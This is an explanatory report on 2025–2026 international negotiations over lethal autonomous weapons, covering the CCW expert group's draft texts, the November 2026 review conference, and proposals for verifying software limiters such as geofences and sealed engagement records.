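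On 28 September, defence secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on the use of weapons against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that legal reviewers should finish within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Under the memo, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. This may be sensible for troops under drone attack, but having to explain every refusal gives officials a personal reason to approve. The memo therefore puts more pressure on officials to avoid delay without making them bear more of the harm from mistakes.

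Suppliers may want stricter limits than operators do, because they share the blame for an accident but don't lose the battle when a weapon stops. Anthropic sought assurances in its Pentagon contract that the military wouldn't use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be free to use the models in any way it considered lawful and sought to label the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued, according to Broadband Breakfast.

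### The draft rules in Geneva

International rules have developed mainly in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The group's *Rolling text* (2025) sets out the elements of a possible agreement as they stood on 18 December 2025. It recommends that states limit the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements.

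The December text also recommends that people be able to deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon contain a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. A state could therefore claim to follow the text whether its weapon has both safeguards or only one. Suppose that a timer fails in 5% of weapons and a remote stop command fails in 60% of attempts under jamming. If the failures are independent, a weapon with both fails to stop 3% of the time, while one with only the remote stop fails to stop 60% of the time.

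Under another clause, the system shouldn't be able to modify its mission parameters "significantly" without human intervention. This concerns weapons that learn or replan in flight, such as a drone that extends its own search area after finding nothing. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that participants in a January 2026 consultation worried about the word "significantly". Without a definition, the system's developers would decide how large a change it may make.

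Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires its parties to decide whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances, though they don't have to publish the answer. The December text adds that states should also carry out legal reviews of later modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or what effects it is likely to have. A commander could lower a drone's confidence threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing any parts, and the drone might then accept many more civilian vehicles as targets.

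In *Box IV* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, asked states to delete "significant" here as well. Deleting it would be impractical, because operators draw a new boundary for every mission and can't hold a full review each time. A clearer rule would have reviewers approve a range of settings and require another review before anyone goes outside it. The campaign also warned that simulations can't reliably predict how complex systems behave. This objection applies strongly to learned target profiles, which have failed when the weather or camera angle changed.

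The group revised the text twice more in 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) and the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describe the draft that delegates had at the last session.

| Subject | Text of December 2025 | Draft of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Target types, time, area and number of engagements | States should limit them | Limits kept |
| Mission parameters | No significant change by the system without human intervention | Only a human can change them |
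| Stopping the weapon | Timely deactivation, a built-in mechanism, or both | Ability to deactivate or neutralise it |
| Permitted targets | Military objects | Restriction removed |
| Predictability and reliability | No separate requirement | Requirement added |

The ICRC wanted states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It warned, for example, that a civilian bus could carry soldiers for a while and then return to civilian use before the weapon strikes. It also proposed a ban on weapons whose target profile represents people, partly because armed groups and police forces could acquire or modify them.

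The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, noted that the text wasn't yet public, but delegates' statements reveal parts of it. In a United Nations transcript of the last day, Turkey named the paragraph on legal reviews as one of those that use "must", where the December text had "should". Turkey said this wording only reflects obligations a state already has. It also said the paragraph on mission parameters still allows autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human has authorised.

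The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. A drone that can search for any tank therefore counts as an autonomous weapon, even if its operators say they built it to follow a pilot's choice. He distinguished this from an attack on a specific group of targets chosen by people, such as one formation. A Brimstone missile fired at a column that the crew has identified might fall outside the definition, depending on how much of the target selection is left to the missile.

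The final changes disappointed supporters of a treaty. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch nevertheless considered the result a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

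### Two more years of talks

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, had to decide on negotiations. On the third day, the ICRC warned in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that states must act immediately to preserve human control over the use of force.

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters, reports in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. WGCU reports that the United States had suggested spending five years on non-binding guidelines.

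Russia had given its reasons at the preparatory meeting in September, arguing that existing law fully covers these weapons, that they could reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Limiters are one such form, so under this position the operator would decide how strict they have to be. China and Britain welcomed the experts' report and supported a new mandate but did not commit to a treaty at that meeting.

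The CCW has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. The conference gave a group of experts a two-year mandate to work out an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that it chose the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak).

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had supported a General Assembly committee's call for negotiations the month before. At least 35 of those states don't belong to the CCW. They could support a treaty negotiated outside it, like the ban on anti-personnel mines. But the main military powers could then stay out of that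 treaty, as the United States and Russia stayed out of the mine ban.

### What an outsider can check

Whatever states agree on by 2028, other governments will find it hard to tell whether a weapon contains the limiter its owner claims. An inspector can measure a drone's fuel tank, count its warheads and look for a self-destruct charge, all physical features that limit the weapon's range and damage. But a geofence or confidence threshold is stored in memory, and the owner can change it after the inspector leaves.

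Inspectors could record a hash of the approved software and compare it with hashes of the software on weapons they pick at random. If 5% of a large fleet carried altered software, checking 59 drones would give a 95% chance of finding at least one altered drone. But a state with a few hours' warning could reload the approved version on the whole fleet. Even unaltered software would prove little about scope, because operators enter the boundary and the target type before each mission and could set a geofence around an entire country.

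States also have a military reason to refuse such inspections, since an enemy who learned the findings could use them to cause false stops. Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data. The December text does not provide for outside inspections. It calls for internal investigations of incidents and a voluntary exchange of practices on legal reviews, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

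Analysts can learn more after a weapon has been used. Symantec reconstructed Stuxnet's target checks from captured copies, and Ukrainian specialists examined the code of drones from Zaporizhzhia. Such work can show that a limiter was missing or badly designed, but it often can't show which boundary the operator set on a particular flight or why the weapon selected a particular target. Encryption can also hide the evidence, as it did with Gauss, and a self-destruct mechanism that works may destroy the record along with the weapon.

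Outsiders can sometimes test a claim without seeing any code, as investigators did with the M85 bomblet in Lebanon. Suppose a state says its self-destruct mechanism fails at most 1% of the time, and investigators find 8 intact weapons from 200 launches. If the claim were true, they would find 8 or more only about once in 1,000 such cases. This method requires a reliable count of launches. Estonia could count the Ukrainian drones that entered its airspace, but it had only a rough idea of how many had flown nearby.

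Sealed records could fill part of the gap. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep a record of each engagement and use cryptographic codes to show that nobody had altered it. For a limiter, the record would include the software version, the boundary, the estimated position and the reason for each decision. The state would give an international body only a hash, a short code computed from the record that reveals nothing about the mission. After a suspicious strike, the state would hand over the record, and the body would check it against the hash.

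A state could still withhold the record or fail to register some launches. A genuine record can also be wrong, because a spoofed drone would log a position inside its geofence while flying over a neighbouring country. Investigators would have to compare the log with radar tracks and where the drone came down.
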